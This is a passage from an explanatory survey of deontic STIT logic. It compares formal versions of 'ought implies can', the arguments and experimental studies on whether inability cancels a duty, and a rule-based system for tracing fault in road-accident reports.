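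| Tom's phone rings | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bob does not hit the bullseye | yes | yes | no | no |
| Katie steals | yes | no | no | yes |

Of the three, only □[i]φ gets every undisputed case right except Katie's, and it gets hers right too if we describe it as a compulsion to try. It is the best of the three for STIT, but it applies to everything settled, including the locked door, so φ should describe something the agent does. Even then, it does not distinguish an addict from a prisoner, because it expresses that there is no alternative but not why.

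The definition also loses information that duality would keep. Under duality, ability can be defined from compulsion, because ABLE φ is ¬COMPELLED ¬φ. Loets and Zakkou compare their definition with the relation between necessity and contingency, which are interdefinable without being duals. There, p is necessary if it is true and not contingent, and contingent if neither p nor ¬p is necessary. But ability can't be defined from compulsion in their sense. Suppose a moment has two worlds and φ is true in only one of them. If each world is a separate choice, the agent is able to bring about φ and able to bring about ¬φ. If both worlds form a single choice, the agent is able to do neither. In both models only tautologies are compelled, so COMPELLED φ and COMPELLED ¬φ are false, and no formula built from φ and COMPELLED distinguishes the models. A designer who adopts this definition must therefore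 keep ABLE as the basic operator.

### Later replies

Santorio's theory offers a way to keep duality without either bad conclusion about Billy. *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* sets out a version in which "able" means ordinary possibility together with a presupposition that, wherever the subject does the act, some state of the subject is causally sufficient for it. If Billy's coma counts as such a state, he is able to stay and unable to leave, and duality implies only that he is compelled to stay. The theory handles Ada's case less well. No state of hers is sufficient for drawing red or for drawing black, so "Ada cannot but draw red" is neither true nor false, and Loets and Zakkou could repeat that it should be false.

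Kendrick sides with Loets and Zakkou against duality. He also cites Willer, though Willer's formal system still defines its necessity operator as the dual of "can". Kendrick's own argument compares "able" with plural nouns. "The professors went to lunch" means all of them went, but "The professors didn't go to lunch" means none did. Similarly, he says, "able" requires a guarantee in positive sentences, whereas "not able" means the act is not even possible. He notes that other expressions that are strong in positive sentences and weak under negation tend to be words for "some" in languages with no matching word for "all". If "able" follows this pattern, it should lack a matching word for compulsion, as Hackl claimed for English, French, German, Hindi and several other languages.

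That is an argument about vocabulary, and Kendrick's theory undermines the argument about Ada. If "not able" means "not possible", line 1 is false because she may draw a red card, and line 3 is false because she may draw a black one. "Cannot but φ" then means ¬◇¬φ, which is □φ, so his account gives the English phrase the same truth conditions as □[i]φ in STIT.

In a draft, Kaufmann (2026) proposes that possibility modals pick out several possibilities together, restricted by a parameter that makes a difference only when an agent's choices are at issue. Where it makes no difference, "can" is an ordinary possibility operator with an ordinary dual. This fits Willer's observation about subjects that are not agents, such as darts. If a dart can't hit the board, it cannot but not hit it.

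## Choosing a version of “ought implies can”

Duty and ability are not duals, so a logic with operators for both leaves them unconnected unless its designer adds an axiom. The usual choice is "ought implies can", which philosophers often credit to Kant and which resembles a Roman legal maxim that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. The slogan covers several principles because "can" has several readings. Van Berkel and Lyon first published their list of ten such principles in 2021.

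### The ten versions

| Version | Formula | Plain reading | Discussed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | MUST φ → ¬MUST ¬φ | The agent's duties do not contradict one another. | von Wright, who called it Bentham's Law |
| Actual possibility | MUST φ → ◇φ | What the agent must do can still happen. | J. A. van Eck |
| Ability | MUST φ → ABLE φ | The agent has a choice that guarantees it. | Horty |
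| Violability | MUST φ → ◇¬φ | It can still fail to happen. | Alan Ross Anderson and O. K. Moore |
| Refrainability | MUST φ → ◇[i]¬[i]φ | The agent can refrain from seeing to it. | Alvin Goldman |
| Opportunity | MUST φ → (◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | It can still go either way. | David Copp |
| Ability with opportunity | MUST φ → (ABLE φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | The agent can guarantee it, and it is not already settled. | Vranas |
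| Control | MUST φ → (ABLE φ ∧ ABLE ¬φ) | The agent can guarantee it and can guarantee the opposite. | Michael Stocker |
| Normative possibility | MUST φ → MUST ◇φ | It ought to be possible. | Jaakko Hintikka |
| Normative ability | MUST φ → MUST ABLE φ | The agent ought to be able to guarantee it. | Marcel van Ackeren and Michael Kühler |

With the simple operator, refrainability is equivalent to violability, because an agent refrains from φ whenever her choice does not guarantee φ, and she has such a choice unless φ is settled. Stocker's phrase "able not to do it" therefore supports control only if it means being able to guarantee the opposite. If it means being able to refrain, his principle is ability with opportunity.

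### Four duties

Van Berkel and Lyon's own test case is a duty to bring about an eclipse of the moon. They treat an eclipse as something that may or may not happen, whatever the agent does. Real eclipses are settled long in advance, which makes a different case. Together with two duties of Nora's, this gives four examples:

- **The station.** Nora has a duty to be there at noon. Her only ideal world is w5, where the caretaker leaves the door unlocked and she has a choice that gets her there.
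- **An open eclipse.** Each of the agent's choices contains a world with an eclipse and a world without one, and the ideal worlds are those with an eclipse.
- **A settled eclipse.** The eclipse happens in every world of the moment, and the ideal worlds lie inside the moment.
- **Tom's phone.** Nora has a duty that it ring, and w1 and w2 are ideal. She can make it ring by dialling, but she can't keep it silent, because a colleague may call.

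The table shows which duties stand and which lapse under each version.

| Version | The station | An open eclipse | A settled eclipse | Tom's phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | stands | stands | stands | stands |
| Actual possibility | lapses | stands | stands | stands |
| Ability | lapses | lapses | stands | stands |
| Violability, refrainability | stands | stands | lapses | stands |
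| Opportunity | lapses | stands | lapses | stands |
| Ability with opportunity | lapses | lapses | lapses | stands |
| Control | lapses | lapses | lapses | lapses |
| Normative possibility | stands | stands | stands | stands |
| Normative ability | stands | lapses | stands | stands |

Under actual possibility, Nora is released from her promise, but people can still have a duty to bring about an eclipse. Van Berkel and Lyon conclude that "can" has to involve the agent. Violability does not rule out a duty to bring about an open eclipse, because anyone can fail to cause one. The ability version rules out that duty but still allows a duty to bring about a settled eclipse, because ABLE φ is true whenever φ is settled.

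### How a logic yields each version

A designer who models duty by ideal worlds cannot simply add any of these formulas as an axiom. Every tautology is a duty in such models, so if violability held for every φ, a contradiction would have to be possible. Every version that implies violability has the same problem.

Van Berkel and Lyon therefore constrain the ideal worlds with conditions D2 to D5 from the model of duty. Where a version implies violability, they also strengthen the duty operator on the left of the arrow.

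| Version | Duty on the left of the arrow | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Normative possibility | MUST φ | none |
| Violability, refrainability | MUST φ ∧ ◇¬φ | none |
| Logical possibility | MUST φ | D2 |
| Actual possibility | MUST φ | D2, D3 |
| Opportunity | MUST φ ∧ ◇¬φ | D2, D3 |
| Ability | MUST φ | D3, D5 |
| Ability with opportunity | MUST φ ∧ ◇¬φ | D3, D5 |
| Control | MUST φ ∧ ABLE ¬φ | D3, D5 |
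| Normative ability | MUST φ | D4 |

Conditions D3 and D5 together ensure that the agent is able to do what duty requires. By D5, some choice consists entirely of ideal worlds, and by D3 that choice lies inside the moment. Whatever is true in all ideal worlds is true throughout that choice, so the agent can guarantee it. The strengthened operators achieve less, because defining "duty" as a duty that can be violated makes violability true by definition. Van Berkel and Lyon concede that this may look ad hoc.

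D3 is also stronger than the ability version requires, and it gives Nora an unwelcome duty to stay away from the station. The ability version is valid as long as one choice in the moment consists entirely of ideal worlds, even if other ideal worlds lie outside the moment. Suppose w1, w2 and w5 are ideal. Dialling Tom's number is then a wholly ideal choice, so Nora can do whatever she has a duty to do. She has no duty to be at the station, because she is not there in w1, and no duty to stay away, because she is there in w5. She has a duty to dial or be at the station, which she can now meet only by dialling. None of van Berkel and Lyon's sixteen logics has exactly this weaker condition, but it gives a designer the ability version without forbidding impossible acts.

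Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, replaces the ideal worlds with a list of sets of worlds for each moment. MUST φ is true at a moment if the set of worlds where φ is true is on that moment's list. An agent can then have a duty without having every duty that follows from it, and tautologies need not be duties. Each version of "ought implies can" becomes a separate axiom with its own condition on the list. For violability, every listed set must leave out at least one of the moment's worlds. For ability, every listed set must contain all the worlds in at least one choice available at that moment.

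The formula for logical possibility changes to MUST φ → ¬MUST ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. The new and old formulas are equivalent in models with ideal worlds, but in van Berkel's models neither implies the other. The new formula rules out a duty to do something contradictory but allows two conflicting duties, whereas the old one rules out conflicting duties but allows an agent whose only duty is contradictory.

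### Which versions commit one to others

Van Berkel uses these models to work out which versions imply which others. An arrow means that anyone who accepts the version on the left must accept the one on the right:

control → ability with opportunity → ability → actual possibility → logical possibility

ability with opportunity → opportunity → actual possibility

opportunity → violability ↔ refrainability

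Most of the arrows follow directly from the formulas. The step from actual to logical possibility holds because a duty with contradictory content would require a contradiction to be possible.

The four duties show why the arrows do not run backwards. In van Berkel's models, the agent may have just one duty, so each example can serve as a countermodel:

- The station duty satisfies logical possibility and violability but not actual possibility.
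- The open eclipse satisfies opportunity but not ability.
- The settled eclipse satisfies ability but not violability.
- Tom's phone satisfies ability with opportunity but not control.

The two normative versions neither imply nor follow from any of the other eight. Van Berkel uses two small models to show this for normative possibility and violability. The first has a single moment with two worlds, and the agent's only duty is p, which is true in just one of them. The duty is violable, but normative possibility fails because ◇p, which is true in both worlds, is not a duty. The second model has a single world, where p is true and is a duty. Since ◇p and p are true in the same worlds, ◇p is also a duty and normative possibility holds, but nobody could violate the duty.

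Van Berkel and Lyon originally concluded that normative ability implies normative possibility. Van Berkel later corrected this as a general claim, because deriving MUST ◇φ from MUST ABLE φ requires a principle unrelated to "can", namely that duties extend to their consequences. The implication does hold in models with ideal worlds, because normative possibility holds in all of them. If φ is true in an ideal world, it is possible in that world's own moment.

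Some versions become equivalent if every duty is a duty to act, so that MUST φ implies MUST [i]φ. Applying the actual possibility version to [i]φ then gives ◇[i]φ, which is ABLE φ. This makes the actual possibility version equivalent to the ability version, and the opportunity version equivalent to the version that requires ability with opportunity. Van Berkel expects the normative versions to become equivalent as well. Normative possibility does then imply normative ability, but the converse still needs the step from MUST ABLE φ to MUST ◇φ, which his basic logic does not allow.

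### Searching for a countermodel

Van Berkel and Lyon's calculus turns each clause of the semantics, and each condition on ideal worlds, into a rule for building a model. To test a formula, one assumes it is false at some world and uses the rules to work out what else must hold, adding worlds where necessary and recording which share a moment or a choice and which are ideal. If every way of continuing makes some basic statement both true and false at the same world, the formula has no countermodel, and the steps in reverse order form a proof. If some way of continuing can never lead to such a contradiction, this record describes a countermodel.

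*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* contains a short successful proof, of MUST p → ABLE p in the logic of Horty's dominance rule. In words, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that MUST p is true and ABLE p is false.
2. There is an ideal world z in the moment.
3. No choice guarantees p, so the choice containing z also contains a world u where p is false.
4. Ideal worlds come in whole choices, so u is ideal too.
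5. MUST p is true, so p is true at u, which contradicts step 3.

Van Berkel and Lyon illustrate failure by asking whether logical possibility commits one to normative ability. The only condition is now D2, that every world has at least one ideal world. Suppose that MUST p is true at a world a and MUST ABLE p is false there. Then a has an ideal world b where ABLE p is false, although p is true at b. The choice containing b must therefore contain a world c where p is false. This time nothing makes c ideal, so no clash follows. D2 goes on demanding ideal worlds for the new worlds, and the search would never stop if it always added fresh ones. Van Berkel and Lyon instead reuse worlds that are already there, which gives this countermodel:

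| World | Worlds in the same moment | Worlds in the same choice | Ideal worlds | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | a | b, d | true |
| b | b, c | b, c | b | true |
| c | b, c | b, c | b | false |
| d | d | d | d | true |

Every world has an ideal world, so logical possibility holds for every φ. At a, MUST p is true because p is true at b and d. The only choice at b contains c, where p is false, so ABLE p is false at b and MUST ABLE p is false at a. World d comes from applying the rule for D2, and the countermodel works without it. If p means that an eclipse occurs, the model describes someone whose ideal worlds all contain an eclipse, although nobody in b can ensure one.

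An algorithm needs a rule for when to start reusing worlds. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* uses loop detection. Roughly, the algorithm stops expanding a new world if it descends from a world that carries the same formulas and is ideal for the same agents. The earlier world then stands in for the new one in the countermodel.

### Weak versions and strong ones

"Ought implies can" is attractive because it releases people from impossible demands. Logical possibility is too weak to do this, since it allows both Nora's duty and the eclipse example. Actual possibility rules out Nora's duty but still allows the eclipse example, and the ability version rules out both.

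The ability version has the drawback of excluding duties whose fulfilment depends on other people. Nora cannot have a duty that Tom learn of the delay, because he may ignore her call. At most, she can have a duty to dial. Van Berkel makes a similar objection to the control version, which excludes cases where an agent can contribute to a good outcome but not guarantee it, as when people have to coordinate. The objection applies equally to the ability version. If moving a piano takes two people, neither can guarantee that it moves, so neither has a duty that it move.

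The argument for violability concerns duties that nobody could break. Von Wright observed that a command to open a window or keep it closed demands nothing, because the person obeys it whatever they do. Van Berkel cites a related argument by Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo that duties are supposed to give reasons for behaving one way instead of another, and that a duty that is bound to be fulfilled gives no such reason.

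But violability does not fit with the principle that duties extend to their logical consequences. If Nora has any duty at all, it has every tautology as a consequence, and violability excludes duties to bring about tautologies. So a logic with both principles implies that nobody has any duties. Van Berkel's remedy is to let duties extend only to consequences that are not already settled:

(MUST φ ∧ □(φ → ψ) ∧ ¬□ψ) → MUST ψ

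Together with logical possibility, this rule implies actual possibility. Suppose Nora has a duty to do something impossible. It is then settled that if she does it, a contradiction is true, but the contradiction itself is not settled. By the rule, she has a duty to bring about the contradiction, which logical possibility excludes. Anyone who accepts both the rule and logical possibility must therefore accept that Nora's duty to be at the station lapses.

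The control version rules out some duties that people can both keep and break. If Nora has promised to make Tom's phone ring, she keeps the promise by dialling and breaks it if she does nothing and nobody else calls. Yet under the control version she has no duty to make it ring, because a colleague might call. The possibility of someone else's call does not seem to release her from her promise. Blumberg's two-button case has the same structure. He uses it against the principle that people have a duty to do something only if they are able not to do it.

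Vranas and von Wright both seem to favour something close to ability with opportunity, which avoids this result. Vranas does not count refrainability as a version of "ought implies can". Van Berkel and Lyon conjecture that this is because an agent can always refrain from the impossible.

Hintikka proposed the more modest principle that it ought to be the case that whatever is a duty is possible, MUST(MUST φ → ◇φ). This allows for an actual duty that nobody can meet, and van Berkel and Lyon treat it as a judgement about "ought implies can" rather than a version of it. Its counterpart for ability, MUST(MUST φ → ABLE φ), is a theorem of the logic with D3 and D4.

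Of the ten versions, only normative ability keeps Nora's duty to be at the station while removing the duty to bring about an open eclipse. It would suit a designer who thinks that a locked door does not cancel a promise but that nobody is responsible for an eclipse. Its weakness is that it depends on what the agent can do in the ideal worlds, so the modeller has to describe the moments and choices in those worlds as well as the actual ones.

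### Dropping the link

A designer who thinks a duty can outlast the ability to fulfil it may prefer no link between the two. In an ideal-worlds model, this means using D1 alone. MUST g and ¬◇g can then both be true, as they are when w5 is Nora's only ideal world. But normative possibility remains a theorem, and if two duties conflict, there are no ideal worlds, which makes everything a duty.

Van Berkel's basic logic drops "ought implies can" completely. Its only two laws for MUST are that logically equivalent statements have the same status and that duties do not vary within a moment. It can describe a duty that the agent cannot meet, a duty that cannot be broken, or a conflict between two duties, without making everything else a duty.

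Conflicts of duty led E. J. Lemmon to reject "ought implies can" in 1962. He thought it a plain fact that people sometimes both ought and ought not to do something. Suppose that the door is unlocked, and that Nora has promised one person to be at the station at noon and another to be at the library. Let s stand for her being at the station and l for her being at the library. Lemmon's argument then runs as follows:

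| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MUST s ∧ MUST l | she made both promises |
| 2 | MUST(s ∧ l) | line 1, combining duties |
| 3 | ◇(s ∧ l) | line 2, actual possibility |
| 4 | ¬◇(s ∧ l) | she cannot be in two places at once |

Lemmon blamed line 3. Van Berkel blames line 2, and the example supports him. Nora can go to the station or stay away from it, and the same is true of the library, so each duty on its own satisfies even the control version. Trouble arises only when the two duties are combined into one that she cannot meet. So people who believe in conflicts of duty can accept "ought implies can" if they restrict the combining of duties. Van Berkel suggests allowing it only when the agent can meet both duties together:

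(MUST φ ∧ MUST ψ ∧ ◇(φ ∧ ψ)) → MUST(φ ∧ ψ)

For a logic with the ability version, he replaces ◇(φ ∧ ψ) with ABLE(φ ∧ ψ). He also offers an axiom on which an agent who cannot fulfil two duties together still has a duty to fulfil at least one of them, unless it is already settled that one or the other will be fulfilled. Nora would then have a duty to be at the station or the library, so going home would be wrong.

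## Judging whether inability cancels a duty

Whether to build "ought implies can" into a logic depends partly on whether the principle is true. If it is true, Nora's duty to be at the station ended when the caretaker locked the door. If it is false, she still had the duty and failed to fulfil it, although the locked door excuses her.

### Arguments for the principle

Some claims about duty sound absurd because nobody could meet the duty. Blumberg quotes Bart Streumer's example, "You ought to travel back in time and prevent the crusades", and a similar one from Peter Graham, in which somebody ought to end all suffering by snapping their fingers. Ending all suffering would be very good, so something else must be wrong with the claim. According to the principle that "ought" implies "can", the claim is false because nobody is able to do this.

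Opponents can explain the absurdity in other ways. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 1984 that "ought" implies "can" only in conversation. People usually tell others what they ought to do to get them to do it, so saying it suggests that they can. That makes the claim about the crusades strange to say even if it is true. The example may also fail for a reason unrelated to ability, since nobody has promised to prevent the crusades and people do not always have a duty to bring about a good result. Nora did make a promise, and "Nora ought to be at the station, but she can't get out" is not absurd.

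R. M. Hare and Streumer also argue from the role of "ought" in deliberation. A person who asks "What ought I to do?" wants to choose among the things she can do, so an answer she can't act on is useless to her. But "ought" may have more than one use. *how ought exceeds but implies can* (2017) tests a theory on which "ought" claims both describe people's responsibilities and encourage people to fulfil them, and only the encouragement depends on their being able to. On this theory, telling Nora to go is pointless once the door is locked, but the description of her responsibility remains true.

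Blumberg also mentions Hughes's (2018) reply that an argument from guidance works only if it also justifies "may implies can", and that it does not justify this. If Ann may save both people although she has only one lifesaver, "may implies can" is false, so an argument that depends on it fails.

Peter Vranas gave a more systematic argument in 2007, with three premises:

1. An obligation to do something is a reason to do it.
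2. Reasons for action concern only actions that the agent could potentially perform.
3. An agent could potentially perform only those actions that they have both the ability and the opportunity to perform.

It follows that people are obliged to do only what they have the ability and opportunity to do. An opponent will reject the second premise because Nora's promise still seems to count in favour of her being at the station, which explains why she should ring Tom and apologise. A defender can answer that she has a separate reason to ring, since Tom is waiting. The second premise is therefore about as controversial as the conclusion. In *Reasons and Impossibility* (2007), Streumer defends a similar claim, that nobody has a reason to do the impossible. Henne, Semler and colleagues (2019), in *Against Some Recent Arguments for ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, reply that Streumer's arguments do not support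 the principle.

### Arguments against it

Lemmon's conflicts of duty do not refute the principle, since a logic can accommodate them by restricting which duties combine.

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument concerns people who make themselves unable to keep their obligations. In his example, Adams promises to meet Brown but goes to a film instead, knowing that he will be too far away to keep the appointment. If inability cancels duties, Adams has no duty to meet Brown once the film has started, so he has freed himself from a promise by making sure that he would break it. Defenders of the principle reply that Adams did wrong when he went to the film, and that this is what we blame him for.

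Unwillingness raises a similar question. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, discusses Michael Zimmerman's example of a man whose former girlfriend has invited him to her wedding. The best thing he can do is go and behave well, but if he accepts the invitation he will in fact behave badly. "Possibilists" say that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. "Actualists" deny this, because accepting would turn out worse than declining. On the actualist view, his own bad character releases him from a duty, much as Adams's trip to the cinema would under "ought implies can". Someone who accepts "ought implies can" need not be an actualist, since the wedding guest is able to behave well.

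In his 2011 paper *'Ought' and Ability*, Graham argues that a person can have a duty he is unable to meet. Suppose someone is about to kill an innocent person and cannot stop himself. Others may use force to prevent the killing. Graham explains this by saying that the killer would be doing wrong, and so breaching a duty. This explanation is open to question, because people may also use force to stop a sleepwalker with a knife, who does nothing wrong. Even if Graham is right, his case concerns a duty to refrain, and his own view still makes duties to act depend on ability.

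The principle is hardest to defend for duties that depend on what the agent has reason to believe. Cohen (2017), in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, calls these subjective duties and distinguishes them from objective duties, which depend on all the relevant facts. Before Nora tries the door, her evidence suggests that she can leave, so she has a subjective duty to set off for the station even though she cannot get there. Cohen therefore limits the principle to objective duties. Blumberg reports that Graham and Alex King (2019) argue against it for subjective duties and do not accept it for objective ones either.

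### Experiments on "ought" and "can"

Both sides appeal to what people ordinarily say, and since 2015 several teams have tested what people do say. Buckwalter and Turri, in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, report eight online experiments with participants in the United States, about 40 for each version of a story. In the first, 80 people read that Walter had promised to collect Brown from the airport but was unable to, because of either a serious car accident or depression. They chose one of four statements combining "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". In the accident version 80% chose "obligated but not able", as did 88% in the depression version. The accident is the better test, because only 32% of those who read about depression agreed that Walter was literally unable to go.

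The pattern held in other stories. When a bystander's legs had been paralysed since birth, 95% of readers said that he ought to save a drowning girl but could not. The paralysis was lifelong, so they were not just remembering a duty he had before it. The figure was also 95% when no human could have swum fast enough to save her.

One experiment compared moral with legal obligation to check that participants did not attribute duties indiscriminately. When the bystander was paralysed, 78% said that he was morally obligated but unable, while 74% said that he was neither legally obligated nor able. But 61% denied that he had a legal obligation even when he could have saved the girl. The legal answers therefore mostly reflect a belief that the law does not require rescue, and are little evidence about whether inability cancels a duty.

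Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa, in *Does ought imply can?*, argued in 2017 that "obligated but not able" might just summarise the story, in which Walter first acquires an obligation and then loses the ability to meet it. They gave 123 people the accident story with one of three sets of answers:

- With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated but not able".
- When the order of the clauses was reversed, 47.5% chose "not able, but obligated".
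- When the answers used "even if" and "because", only 5% chose "obligated, even if not able", and 88% chose "not obligated, because not able".

In a further study, 43 people answered the original question, and those who chose "obligated but not able" then answered a question about what they meant. Of the 31 who accepted that Walter was literally unable to go, 23 said they did not mean that he was still obligated after the accident.

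Kurthy and colleagues then retold four of the stories, made the inability more explicit, and asked participants whether, in their personal opinion, the person was still obligated. The table compares the share who attributed a duty to someone unable to meet it.

| Story | Buckwalter and Turri | Kurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Walter, injured in a car accident, cannot collect Brown | 80% | 1% |
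| A paralysed playground worker cannot clear broken glass | 88% ("duty"), 98% ("ought") | 14% |
| A lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers | 93% | 21% |
| A paralysed bystander cannot save a drowning girl | 88% | 27% |

The connectives "because" and "even if" could influence people's answers. To check, Kurthy and colleagues dropped them for half of the participants in the playground study, and 84% still said that the worker was not obligated, compared with 88% of those who saw the connectives. Some of those who did attribute a duty had a different one in mind. For example, several said that the lifeguard should at least try to save both swimmers, which she can do. Given the follow-up questions, the second column is on the whole the better guide to what people think, at least when the inability is nobody's fault.

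Results differ when people cause their own inability. *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments, and *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) describes the first. Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version he leaves at half past eleven and his car breaks down. In the other he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until a quarter to twelve. Participants rated whether at that time it was "still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon". After the breakdown 68% denied it, but when Adams had stayed at home on purpose 60% agreed. One participant explained, "Adams won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to".

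Cohen reports a later study by Michael Hannon that repeated the version in which Adams stays at home. Most participants (70%) again agreed with the statement. Hannon then asked which of three descriptions fitted their view. Of those who had agreed, 58% chose the description that Adams ought to have met Brown because he should have left earlier, which is compatible with "ought implies can". A large minority did not choose it, so the study weakens the evidence against the principle but does not reverse it.

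An experiment by Mizrahi, which Cohen also describes, resembles Nora's case. A professor promises to see a student and then gets locked in a classroom. Participants rated three statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 2.03 for the statement that he can keep his promise, 3.64 for the statement that he ought to, and 2.6 for the statement that he is to blame. Each statement began with an instruction to consider all the facts. Cohen objects that this leaves it unclear whether "ought" concerns the time before or after the door locked.

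In a dissertation, Thompson (2019) repeated part of the experiment by Chituc and colleagues, asking participants to think aloud as they answered and interviewing them afterwards. The ratings again seemed to show that people reject the principle, but the participants' explanations did not support this. Ratings alone are therefore weak evidence about what people mean by "ought".

### What blame shows about duty

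In their last experiment, Buckwalter and Turri told 79 people about Walter's accident, then asked some about obligation and others about blame. In the first group, 85% said he was obligated but unable. In the second, 97% said he was unable and not to blame. They suggest that ordinary morality may include the principle "blame implies can" instead of "ought implies can".

Cohen points out that this principle is hard to state. If people are to blame only for failing to do what they can do now, a lifeguard who let a child drown an hour ago would be to blame only if she could still save the child, so the principle would have to be about what people could do earlier. Walter's accident does not test the principle, which is about people who are to blame, because participants agreed that Walter was not to blame.

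Henne and colleagues think that many philosophers accept "ought implies can" because of an argument from blame. Nobody is to blame for failing to do what they cannot do, and people have a duty to do something only if they would be to blame for not doing it, so people have a duty to do only what they can. Adams is a counterexample to the first premise, since he is to blame for missing lunch even though by a quarter to twelve he cannot get there. The second premise fails if someone can break a duty and have a good excuse, because that person had a duty but is not to blame.

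Feelings about blame can also distort judgements about duty. Buckwalter and Turri describe "excuse validation", in which people claim that no rule was broken when they see that someone broke one blamelessly. That could explain why so many deny that Walter still has an obligation. Cohen suggests the opposite bias for Adams. People want to blame him, so they may say that he still ought to meet Brown because this helps to justify the blame.

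In the second experiment by Chituc and colleagues, 195 people read about an adviser who has promised to meet his employer at a train, but whose car breaks down on the way. Ratings of whether he ought to keep the promise correlated with ratings of blame, but not with ratings of whether he could keep it. Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the third experiment, keeping only the participants who denied that the agent could keep his promise, and found that "ought" ratings correlated with both blame (r = 0.40) and ability (r = 0.32).

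Neither set of correlations settles whether "ought" logically implies "can". The principle predicts that nobody who understands the case will affirm "ought" and deny "can". It makes no prediction about whether people who are more confident that he cannot do it will also be more confident that he has no duty. The relevant evidence is how many people accept MUST φ ∧ ¬ABLE φ after they have understood the question.

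Even that number would not settle what a logic should contain. Henne and colleagues compare "ought" with "bachelor". If competent speakers readily called someone who isn't male a bachelor, "bachelor" would not entail "male". Cohen replies, citing Zimmerman and Vranas, that an entailment between concepts need not be obvious to everyone who has them. Nair goes further and doubts that there are any truths that no competent, clear-headed person would reject. In Nair's view, a deontic logic is a theory like any other and must be tested against moral arguments as well as judgements about sentences.

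People who reject "ought implies can" still understand the words "ought" and "can", so a designer can leave the principle out of the basic logic without deciding that it is false. If it is an optional axiom, both sides can state their views in the same language.

### One promise in three logics

Suppose that no caretaker is involved. At eleven Nora decides that she would rather not meet Tom, locks herself in and drops the key out of the window. At eleven she had two choices: setting off, which guaranteed g (that she is at the station at noon), or locking herself in, which guaranteed ¬g. Everyone can agree that MUST g and ABLE g are both true at eleven and that, by locking the door, she makes this formula true:

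MUST g ∧ [i]¬g ∧ ◇g

The logics differ on whether an agent still has a duty after she sees to it that she will fail in it, when she could have done otherwise.

**The duty lapses.** If the agent must always have a choice that contains only ideal worlds, MUST g is false from the time the door is locked, because she gets to the station in none of the worlds still open to her. She breaks her duty at eleven and does not break another at noon, though she may have new duties, such as ringing Tom. This answers Sinnott-Armstrong, because Adams cannot escape his duty without violating it.

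The formula does not cover risks. Suppose Nora takes an unreliable bus when she could have walked. Since the bus might arrive on time, taking it does not guarantee ¬g. If it breaks down, her duty lapses and she has never made the formula true. A designer could instead give her a duty to guarantee that she is there, MUST [i]g. She would then break this duty by taking the bus, even if it arrived on time.

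If ideal worlds can lie outside the moment, MUST g remains true even after Nora is locked in. She breaks the duty at noon, when MUST g ∧ ¬g is true and Tom is left waiting. This fits the promise, which was about noon. But the same formula is true whether Nora threw away the key or the caretaker locked her in by mistake, so the logic cannot distinguish the two cases. It also needs a rule that ends the duty at the deadline, or next week she will still have a duty to have been at the station.

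**The duty persists, and inability can excuse Nora.** Whether she is excused has to depend on how she lost the ability to leave. Excusing anyone who is unable to meet a duty when it falls due would excuse Nora even if she threw away the key, since she would be just as unable to leave as if the caretaker had locked the door. Excusing only those who were never able to meet the duty is too strict, because Nora could have left earlier even if the caretaker locked her in. On one definition, she has an excuse if there was no earlier time at which she made the displayed formula true.

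Without the condition ◇g, Nora would have no excuse even if the caretaker had locked her in, because agents trivially see to whatever is settled.

| Logic | Behind the locked door | At noon | If the caretaker had locked her in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duty lapses | no duty, because she broke it at eleven | no further breach | no breach |
| The duty persists | she has the duty | a breach | a breach |
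| The duty persists, with excuses | she has the duty | a breach without an excuse | a breach with an excuse |

Nora is at fault in exactly the same cases under the first and third logics, because in both, fault depends on what she did at eleven. The two logics differ only on whether someone who fails through no fault of their own has broken a duty. If Nora owes Tom an apology after the caretaker's mistake, and not just an explanation, that favours the third.

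None of these definitions covers carelessness. Suppose the caretaker locks up at half past eleven every day and Nora knows it. Staying upstairs does not guarantee that she will miss Tom, since the caretaker might be late, but she is still at fault for not leaving earlier or telling the caretaker that she is there.

### Tracing fault in road accidents

Kayser and Nouioua, in *Representing Knowledge about Norms*, deal with this kind of fault in a system for finding the causes of road accidents. Their material is short reports that drivers write for insurance companies, and the aim is for a program to identify the same cause as a human reader would. The program divides each story into numbered states and uses two predicates:

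- Must(F, X, t): in state t, agent X has to achieve effect F.
- Able_To(F, X, t): in state t, some available action of X could achieve F.

The rules assume that an action is available unless there is a reason it isn't, such as a technical fault in the vehicle, the driver's loss of control, or a missing precondition. They also assume that drivers do their duty unless the report implies otherwise. Braking is an action, and stopping is the effect it achieves.

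Something has gone wrong if X must achieve F in state t but an incompatible effect F′ holds in state t+1. Whether X was able to achieve F determines what kind of anomaly it is:

Must(F, X, t) ∧ Able_To(F, X, t) ∧ Holds(F′, X, t+1) ∧ Incompatible(F, F′) → Anomaly

Must(F, X, t) ∧ ¬Able_To(F, X, t) ∧ Holds(F′, X, t+1) ∧ Incompatible(F, F′) → Derived_Anomaly

The first kind is a basic anomaly, which can count as the cause of the accident. A derived anomaly is a consequence of something that went wrong earlier. To find its source, the system passes the duty back in time. If X must achieve F, has not yet achieved it, and can do so only under precondition P, then X had a duty to make P true in the previous state:

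Must(F, X, t) ∧ ¬Holds(F, X, t) ∧ Precond_Action(F, P) → Must(P, X, t−1)

In the example that Kayser and Nouioua work through, driver A is turning right when B comes the other way, partly in A's lane because B is overtaking a parked vehicle. A is driving slowly and stops. B is driving faster, cannot stop, and scrapes along A's bumper. The system reasons as follows:

1. In state 1 the two vehicles share a lane and are heading towards each other, so both drivers must stop.
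2. In state 2 A has stopped and B has not, so only B has failed in a duty.
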